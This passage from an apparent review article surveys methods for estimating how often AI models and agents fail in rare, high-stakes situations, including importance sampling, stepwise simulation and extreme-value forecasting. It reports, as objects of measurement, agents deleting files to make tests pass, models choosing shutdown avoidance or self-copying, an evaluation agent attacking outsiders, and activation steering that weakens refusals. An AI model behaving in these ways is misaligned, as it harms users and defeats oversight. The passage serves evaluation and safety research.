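The most direct audit is to label a random sample of unflagged prefixes more carefully, with a stronger model or human readers. The tester only needs to recognise high-stakes situations, which are far more common than failures in them. The tester can reuse the 90,000 unflagged prefixes already drawn. These would contain about ten high-stakes prefixes that the classifier missed, which implies about 1,100 misses in total, give or take 350. The tester can then replay each of the ten many times to see whether the model fails there as often as in flagged conversations.

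A smaller audit gives a looser bound on the number of misses. If the tester labels 30,000 unflagged prefixes and finds no misses, then by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, or about 1,000 misses among all the unflagged prefixes. The tester would need about 3 million labels to confirm that the classifier missed fewer than ten.

Most classifiers give a score as well as a yes or no, and the dangerous situations they miss may cluster just below the threshold. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 1,000 of the 1,100 misses. If the tester makes these conversations a third group and replays 20,000 of them, each failure there stands for five conversations instead of 111. The other 70,000 replays would each stand for 141 of the remaining unflagged conversations, but those conversations contain only 100 misses.

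A second search that works differently from the classifier can also help estimate what share of high-stakes cases the classifier catches. For example, access records might show every session in which an agent used live credentials. If that search finds 1,000 high-stakes prefixes and the classifier had flagged 900 of them, the classifier probably catches about 90% overall. The true figure is lower if both methods miss the same unusual cases.

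Signals that are easy to obtain deserve suspicion. Behnam and colleagues compared a surface guess about how much context each message needed with their final label after several stages of checking. The two disagreed for 685 of 1,533 items.

### Pinterest's daily estimates

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The system has run every day for over a year. Instead of a few groups, it gives each item its own chance of selection:

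selection weight = number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from models Pinterest already uses for safety. A language model labels the selected items. Dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection keeps likely violations from counting too heavily in the estimate. The small constant keeps low-scoring items in the sample, and items without a score get the day's median. If the risk scores become less accurate, Dobi and colleagues expect wider error margins instead of a biased estimate.

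Pinterest also tracks how much precision it loses to unequal weights, using the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the worked example, replaying every flagged conversation once gives an effective sample size of about 90,000. The harm-weighted allocation gives about 3,100, so 100,000 replays would answer general questions about the traffic only about as precisely as 3,100 equally weighted replays.

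The labeller's errors are a bigger problem for rare events. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable views, about half of the reported violations are false. In the worked example, a grader with that error rate would report 90 false failures among the 90,000 unflagged replays. Each replay represents 111 conversations, so the estimate would include about 10,000 false failures and 200 real ones.

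Dobi and colleagues give a formula that subtracts the expected false alarms, but to use it here, the tester would need to know the grader's error rate to within about 1 in 100,000. Having people read all 90 reported failures would be easier. Similarly, when a figure jumps unexpectedly, Pinterest sends the items that most influence the estimate to experts.

Pinterest's system shows that a company can run weighted sampling on live traffic for a long time, but outsiders can't tell how accurate the estimates are because the company keeps the actual rates confidential. Pinterest also measures content that already exists, whereas a developer who replays prefixes with a new model has to make the replay realistic, and weighting doesn't help with that.

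### Adaptive testing

The tester can also choose which scenario to run next after seeing the previous result. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tried this on 70 airline-service scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as bookings and cancellations. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. The study used 824 recorded trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario, and tested each selection method by letting it choose which recorded result to reveal next.

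Each scenario had a fixed impact score: 5 if the task called for an irreversible action, 4 if it changed something and involved a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looked something up. The main method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario. Before every trial, it picks a random value from each range, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios with uncertain failure rates sometimes get a high value by chance, so the method keeps exploring them. The best version also used features of each task to guess failure rates for scenarios it hadn't tried.

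With 50 trials, this method found failures with a total impact of 215.4, about 3.5 times the 62.2 found by uniform testing. It used 2.8% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, while uniform testing used 34.2%. A much simpler rule, which usually picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached a total of 205.3. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing high-impact scenarios and repeating those that failed. The advantage over uniform testing shrank as the number of trials grew, and at 700 trials uniform testing found 81% of the possible total impact.

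Failures were common in this experiment. The reported costs imply that uniform testing found about 22 failures in 50 trials and the adaptive method about 44, which gave the adaptive method plenty to learn from. If a model failed once in 100,000 replays, the adaptive method would get almost only passes for most of the budget and would have to rely on the impact scores and task features. The failures also mostly reflected a lack of competence, since the study counted any departure from the reference solution as a failure.

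### Finding failures and measuring rates

The adaptive method's raw failure rate was about 87%, roughly twice the true average across the scenarios. In principle, weighting could correct this. Because the method chooses partly at random, a tester could calculate each scenario's chance of selection at every step and divide each result by that chance. But the chance can be tiny for a scenario that has passed several times, so a late failure there would get a very large weight.

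The failure rate of a single scenario can be biased as well. Suppose a model fails a scenario half the time, and a tester runs it once, then a second time only if the model fails. Half of such testers will report a failure rate of 0%, a quarter will report 50%, and a quarter 100%. The average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because a second trial can offset an early failure but never an early pass.

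Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of selecting tasks from ten agent benchmarks and found the same conflict between finding failures and estimating success rates. Choosing the tasks that a language model judged hardest was the best way to find failures. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, 53.0% of the tasks chosen this way revealed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones. Strategies that spread the tasks over many categories were better for estimating the agents' success rates. Weights can't correct an estimate made from only the hardest tasks, because the easy tasks had no chance of being selected.

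Adaptive methods can instead aim for a good estimate. *TS-Neyman* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose the group where one more draw would reduce the variance most. In the worked example, once the tester has replayed 10,000 flagged conversations and 90,000 others, replaying another unflagged conversation would reduce the variance of the estimated overall rate about 12 times as much as replaying another flagged one. A method that searches for failures would choose the flagged group instead.

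The simplest way to both find failures and estimate their rates is to use separate replays for each. A tester with 100,000 replays might use 30,000 to search for failures adaptively and the other 70,000 for a stratified sample with an allocation fixed in advance. Only the stratified sample would be used to estimate the rates. The tester can use the search results to set the allocation, provided the replays in the stratified sample are new.

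Maji and Ghose Chowdhury caution that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and shouldn't count as safe. Their 70 scenarios weren't sampled from an airline's real requests, so even unbiased failure rates wouldn't show how often customers encounter a failure.

### What heavier sampling cannot reach

Heavier sampling can't add situations that are missing from the logs. If no eligible conversation shows an agent paying an invoice, the estimate for that situation will be zero, however harmful it might be. The variance formula doesn't account for this gap either, because it describes only the traffic in the logs.

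Heavier sampling also helps little when the situation is common and the misbehaviour is rare, because a classifier that reads only prefixes can't tell which ones will lead to a failure. The tester would have to make the model more likely to produce the failure and then correct the estimate for that, as importance sampling over the model's outputs does.

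## Can failures be made more frequent in testing and their true probability recovered?

When a situation is common but the model rarely misbehaves in it, a tester can change the test so that failures happen often, then calculate how often they would have happened without the change. Engineers did this for self-driving cars before anyone tried it on language models.

### From cars to trained agents

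A self-driving car may cover a long distance before another driver cuts dangerously into its lane. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) describes a way to make these events occur sooner in simulation. The researchers start with statistics on how drivers change lanes and alter them to make risky lane changes more common. They run the simulated car in this traffic, then correct the results to estimate how it would perform on real roads. They had tuned the altered traffic by hand in earlier work, but here a program searches for the best alteration. The dangerous lane changes it finds can also be used as test-track scenarios.

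This approach needs a description of what makes traffic dangerous. With an AI agent, we may not know in advance which starting conditions lead to failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied two kinds of agent trained by trial and error in simulation. One had to drive a car around a track without hitting the walls, and the other had to keep a humanoid body standing. After about 300,000 training runs, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would therefore need more runs than training did to have a 95% chance of revealing one fall.

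The finished agent fell too rarely for a program to learn to predict falls from its record, so Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, then tested the finished agent mainly in conditions where the network predicted a high chance of failure.

| Number of runs needed | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
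|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided testing reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 for driving and about 3,000 for the humanoid. It reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34, respectively. A search can stop at one failure, but an estimate has to account for every kind of failure the agent is prone to.

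The estimate uses weights to correct for the guided choice of starting conditions, much as testers do for oversampled logs. A poor prediction network therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With a limited number of runs, though, the estimate will often be too low if the network underrates some dangerous conditions. The method also assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its weaker versions, which may not hold for language models. For example, studying an older model that deletes files by mistake may not help much in predicting when a newer one will delete them to make a test pass.

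Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This was often much faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent no longer fell from any of those conditions, even though it still fell from others. A developer who tests a new model only on prompts where the old one failed could similarly miss the new model's failures on other prompts.

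Guided testing also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never fell during random testing, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen by guided testing was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### The first estimates for language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) extended this problem to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it low probability estimation. They asked how often a model would produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random input from a known distribution, such as a string of random Spanish words. The models were tiny and always chose their most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

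The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once under random sampling.

They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. In importance sampling, a program looks for inputs that make the target token more likely, draws more of those, and weights the results to account for how often such inputs come up in the original source. Activation extrapolation uses ordinary inputs. It records the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the target token.

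Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into an unpredictable 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is infeasible, so importance sampling would probably give an estimate of zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the results as random. Their better extrapolation method splits the model's internal numbers into two parts and treats them as independent. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the data preparation guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated, not that they are independent, which can bias the estimate.

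These experiments are very different from testing an AI agent. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that the behaviour that concerns people involves long outputs or actions in the outside world. The words in real inputs also depend on one another, rather than being chosen independently.

### Importance sampling over outputs

Deployed language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The elicitation probability is the chance that one given prompt produces a certain behaviour when the model answers it once. A tester can estimate it by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often:

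estimated elicitation probability = (1 ÷ k) × the sum, over the answers that fail, of p(answer) ÷ q(answer)

Here k is the number of answers drawn from the altered copy, p(answer) is the probability that the original model writes that exact answer to the prompt, and q(answer) is the same probability for the altered copy. The ratio p ÷ q is the answer's weight. The copy writes a given failing answer with probability q, and the answer then counts as p ÷ q, so on average it contributes q × (p ÷ q) = p. Adding these contributions over all failing answers gives the original model's failure probability. This works only if the copy has some chance of writing every failing answer that the original could write.

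Suppose a prefix ends with a user asking an agent to free up disk space, and the original model would delete the only backup once in 10,000 replays. If the tester replays the prefix 500 times, there is a 95% chance of seeing no deletion. An altered copy might delete the backup in 20% of replays, so 500 replays would contain about 100 deletions. If the original is 2,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of those outputs, the weights are 1 ÷ 2,000. The estimate is then:

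(100 × 1/2,000) ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

If all the weights were equal, the standard error would be about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million replays for the same precision, or 2,500 times as many. In practice the weights vary a lot, so the reduction in replays is much smaller.

### What happened with five open models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this method on five models that anyone can download. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, worded plainly, without tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

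They first showed how much a test can miss when it looks at only a single answer. The single answer in the table is the one a model gives when it always picks its most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
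| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Importance sampling does not remove such errors, and Angell and colleagues list the judge's fallibility as a limitation.

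To make the estimates, the researchers altered each model's internal activations so that it would be less likely to refuse. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original model would almost never write. They used a tenth of the requests to look for a setting that balanced these effects, then applied it to all of them. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 answers by the original model, but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

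The comparison can't show whether estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are accurate, because it left out requests for which the original model gave no harmful answer in 10,000. If exactly one answer in 10,000 was harmful, the true probability could be from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The method produces far smaller figures, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but nobody has checked them against direct sampling.

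Harmful requests are also a small part of ordinary use. In a further experiment, two of the models answered innocent but leading questions, 20 inviting flattery and 20 inviting made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling for any number of answers, with the largest advantage for the rarest misbehaviour.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in the worst rewrite. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a bad estimate for the situation the prompt represents. To estimate a failure rate in real usage, a tester would have to average the elicitation probabilities over a uniform sample of prefixes.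 Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of requests, and suggest estimating probabilities for realistic everyday prompts as future work.

### When the weights become unreliable

An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound quickly. If the original model gives each token a probability 3% lower than the altered copy does, the weight of a 500-token answer is 0.97^500, or about one in 4 million. Another answer of the same length might have a weight near 1. A handful of answers can then determine the estimate, and a second batch of the same size might give a very different estimate.

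Long agent runs make this worse. In principle, a tester can multiply the ratios over all the model's turns. The replies from users and tools cancel out because they follow the same rules for both models. Angell and colleagues give the formula for multi-turn conversations but test only single answers. Replay could help, because a tester who cuts a log just before the critical decision needs to weight only the next action and the reasoning that leads to it.

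The altered copy can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the original model destroys the backup by deleting the file once in 20,000 replays and by overwriting it equally often. The copy deletes the file in 20% of replays but overwrites it only once in 100,000. A test of 500 replays then has a 99.5% chance of containing no overwriting, in which case the estimate will be about half the true value. The tester could not detect this error from the results, since the deletions might all have similar weights. If a single overwriting does occur, its weight of 5 makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

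Testers can limit the overestimates by drawing half the answers from the original model. If they then set q to the average of the two models' probabilities, no weight can exceed 2. Angell and colleagues mix the two models token by token for a similar purpose. Mixing the models doesn't help with failures that neither model produces in the sample.

### Why outsiders cannot use this method

Making the altered copy requires access to the model's internals. The tester then has to calculate the probability of each answer under both the original model and the copy. A customer who uses a commercial model through an API typically gets only the text of the answer. If the model reasons before it answers, the calculation also has to include the reasoning, which the company may hide.

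The developer has everything the method requires, and anyone can apply it to an open model. For a closed model, an outside tester would need the developer's cooperation. Angell and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method might need only output probabilities and the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer, but many customers don't have both.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

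Outsiders can use stepwise rare-event simulation, which needs only the model's answers and a score for how severe each one is. It splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones:

probability of the severe event = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × P(E₃ given E₂) × …

Each event in the chain is a more severe version of the last. Suppose a tester wants to know how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens, which would waste a lot of computing power.

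1. The tester gives the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the new threshold, say 500 tokens.
2. A program makes small random changes to the kept prompts. It accepts a change only if the answer still reaches the threshold, and favours prompts that are more common in the original distribution. It continues until there are 1,000 prompts again.
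3. The tester keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers from this set and raises the threshold again.
4. The tester repeats this until at least a tenth of the current set reaches 20,000 tokens.

In this invented example, that takes four rounds:

| Answer length reached | Share of the current set |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.1 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.1 |
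| 20,000 tokens | 0.3 |

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. The tester needs 1,000 answers at the start and 900 new ones for each of the four rounds, or 4,600 in total. If all the answers were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 20%. Direct sampling would need about 870,000 answers to reach that precision. The real error is larger because many prompts in the later rounds are variations of each other.

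The method needs a severity score that rises gradually. Uesato and colleagues rejected this kind of method because their agents either failed or didn't, with no intermediate scores to guide the search. An agent that might delete a database poses the same problem. A tester could try scoring intermediate events, such as the agent looking at the table, skipping the check for a backup and drafting the delete command. But if some deletions happen without these events, the early rounds will tend to discard the prompts that lead to them, and the estimate may be too low.

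### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework called RARETRAP to apply stepwise simulation to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper covers only excessively long and extremely repetitive answers, both of which have a natural score, and tests the two commercial models only for length.

The method requires prompts that have a known probability and can be changed slightly. The program therefore builds each prompt from 40 tokens selected at random from the vocabulary of a small helper model or of the tested model itself.

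RARETRAP needed as few as 200 evaluations when at least 10% of random prompts caused the behaviour. This was true in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, where the program stopped after ordinary random sampling without using the stepwise method. The rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 3.4 in 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 on 1.3 in 100.

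The results depend heavily on the source of the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of prompts from a small Qwen model. The length of the prompts could also change an estimate several times over, so Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Models can still be compared when they all receive the same prompts. With the small Qwen model's prompts, the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to certainty for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

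The stepwise estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases that Eshra and colleagues checked. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, and they warn that ties, such as many answers of identical length, can bias the estimates.

To apply the method to real usage, a tester would need a program that makes small changes to logged prefixes and determines how common each changed version is in actual traffic. This is difficult for real conversations, though not for random strings of tokens. A coding agent's prefix may contain thousands of lines of code and tool output, and changing one line can make the rest inconsistent.

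### Finding the steps that cause the worst runs

An agent's run has many steps, and complete runs may seldom reach the ones that cause serious failures. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing individual steps to estimate conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in a chosen worst share of runs.

Suppose a run scores 0 if the agent loses data, 0.5 if it makes a smaller mistake and 1 if all goes well. These outcomes occur in 4%, 8% and 88% of runs. The average score is 0.92. The worst 10% of runs consist of the 4% that score 0 and another 6% that score 0.5, so the CVaR at the 10% level is:

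(4 × 0 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.3

The method first runs a small pilot that samples every kind of step equally, then uses the results to build a rough model of how each step can lead to others and how the run might end. It calculates how much the uncertainty about each step affects the CVaR, and uses most of the remaining budget to sample the steps where that uncertainty has the largest effect. For example, it can repeatedly sample what an agent does after a tool returns a wrong value, without waiting for that to happen in a complete run. Replaying a prefix many times similarly samples what the agent does after one point in a log.

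In a simple grid game with a cliff, the squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs that used the same number of steps. Bourigault and colleagues tested language models on workflows in which a model repeatedly reviews an answer to a numerical question about finance. With six model calls per run, the squared error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs.

A small pilot can miss a rare but severe outcome, and the method would then give too small a share to the step that causes it. A safer version bases half of each step's share on how often runs reach that step. This helps if the dangerous step is common and only its bad outcome is rare, but not if the pilot also underestimates how often runs reach the step.

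The method's focus on the worst runs also matters less for very rare failures. If failures occur in fewer runs than the chosen worst share, that share contains all of them plus some perfect runs. In the setting that Bourigault and colleagues analyse, CVaR then moves exactly with the ordinary average, and the same division of the budget is best for both. A CVaR at the 10% level would therefore give little information beyond the average about a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 runs. The method also needs a fixed list of all the states a run can reach, but a coding agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice.

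### How this differs from red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail. A successful search proves that the failure is possible and gives the developer an example to fix, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use.

Triggering failures often and estimating their true probability call for different tests. Suppose an agent can fail from only two starting conditions. Condition A occurs in one run in a million and always leads to failure. Condition B occurs in one run in 100 and leads to failure one time in 1,000. A red team that knew this would test only A, because every test would produce a failure. Yet B causes ten times as many failures in use. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise estimate of the failure probability comes from sampling each condition in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its failure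 probability. In this example, the tester would run B about 316 times as often as A.

Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become importance sampling if the tester can calculate how much more likely the search was to pick each input than the original distribution was. Testers can do this for random strings of words, but not for an attack prompt that a person refined by hand, because nobody can say how likely an ordinary user would be to write it. A red team's success rate therefore can't be converted into a failure rate for the product.

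Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that importance sampling and stepwise simulation, like red-teaming, cause many failures on purpose, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. A harmful chat answer can stay on the tester's computer, but an agent altered to misbehave could do real damage if its test environment isn't properly isolated. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had not even set out to make its agents attack outsiders. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore study forecasts that extrapolate from milder cases and so can work without causing any severe failures.

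## Can behaviour in severe cases be predicted from milder or smaller tests?

People often confuse two ways of forecasting severe failures from tests in which nothing severe happens. A tester might try 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result among 100,000 of the same kind. Or the tester might watch an agent decide whether to delete scratch files, and forecast whether it would delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records.

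Researchers can use statistical theory to predict behaviour across many cases from a few, and they have checked such forecasts against measurements. No comparable theory exists for predicting behaviour in severe situations from mild ones, and results so far conflict on whether models behave better or worse when more is at stake.

### From few prompts to many

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single answer to that prompt is a failure. Because p shows how close each prompt came to causing a failure, a test set with no failures still contains information about risk.

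They convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. The conversion is needed because the score has no upper limit, while a straight line through the probabilities or their logarithms would eventually give probabilities above 1.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure p for every test prompt and convert it to a score.
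2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would exceed each one. With 1,000 test prompts, about 0.1% of all prompts should exceed the highest score and about 0.2% the second highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, plotted against the scores.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation probabilities should follow this pattern, and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

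If S is the share of prompts that score above Q, the fitted line is:

log S = a × Q + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

−log n = a × Q + b

Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign in front of b. This is probably a misprint, because a line with that sign would miss the points used to fit it. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with a plus sign.

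### A worked example

Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the riskiest 0.1% have one of at least 0.001. On the line through these two points, the score rises by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The last two rows extend that line.

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 |
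| 1,000 | 0.001 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 |

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 0.02, or one failure in 50 answers. (With the sign as printed, the formula would give 0.99.)

The forecast is sensitive to errors in the measurements. It would be 0.06 if the second measured value were 0.002 instead of 0.001, and 0.006 if that value were 0.0005. Fitting ten scores instead of two helps a little, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance can still affect the result with only ten.

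A developer may care more about whether any failure will happen than about the worst prompt. In this example, the worst prompt would probably cause no harm if the model answered it once. But if the riskiest 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts all lie on the line, there is about a 40% chance that at least one produces a failure. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous.

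### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts seeking instructions for making it. They calculated the probability that a Claude model would answer each prompt with one particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

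The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The log-normal method does badly because it extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones.

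The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by even more. Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

The probability of one exact sentence is also a narrow measure, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

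A second set of experiments tested for misaligned choices. A model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as ones that could make Claude a sales or medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In an example from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the options were to "create new policies", which counted as power-seeking, or to "analyze the existing policies".

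The Gumbel-tail method's average error for the worst set of instructions was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These averages include cases where the test had already found instructions that made the model favour the misaligned option. Developers need a forecast in the cases where it hadn't, and there the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. The Gumbel-tail method was much better at predicting how many sets of instructions would make the model choose the misaligned option. Its predictions were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with over 12,000 for the log-normal method.

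All these forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them meant measuring the larger set too. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts before releasing a product that will receive a billion would be extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they could not verify this.

### When the test set lacks a dangerous kind of prompt

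The method also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the forecast can be too low when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test. Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a kind that makes the model fail 30% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast would still be 0.02. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about five, and the true worst case would be 15 times the forecast.

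Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically how such a missing kind lowers the forecast. They also found that when the scores do follow a straight line, the forecast tends to be slightly too high, because the riskiest test prompt is usually a little rarer than the method assumes. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low on prompts from a single source.

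Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. Here, by contrast, the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 when compared with the highest probability among 2,050 others. The second set was only about eight times as large as the first, so even a short extrapolation can fail badly when the prompts are as varied as those of real users.

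An offensive first word is a minor failure, and these experiments provide no direct evidence about agents. A uniform sample of logged prefixes would also contain many kinds of situation, some of them too rare to appear in the test. The method is better suited to a group of similar prefixes, such as those where an agent is clearing disk space on a live system. This use would require an estimate of each prefix's elicitation probability, which importance sampling can produce with less compute. Angell and colleagues used such estimates in a forecast of this type, and it predicted the worst cases among unseen rewordings of harmful requests well. However, the unseen set was only about twice the size of the test set, and a random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both.

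### Training a model to be forecastable

If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can compensate for that. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, a program repeatedly and randomly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error.

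They tried this on a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately good at extracting the password, but 0.32% were attacks that a program had optimised against this model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. This training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training the model simply to leak less. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

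Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. A version without safeguards made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by blocking the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Training for forecastability reduced the forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to perform well reduced it by a factor of 15. The advantage over ordinary safety training may therefore depend on the task. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the method improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts and reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2.

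The largest language model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and they tested it only on new examples of the kinds it had trained on. Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. For example, a model could learn to leak the password later in its answer rather than in the first word. They checked for this by sampling longer answers. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the trained model in none.

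### Do multiple-choice answers predict what agents do?

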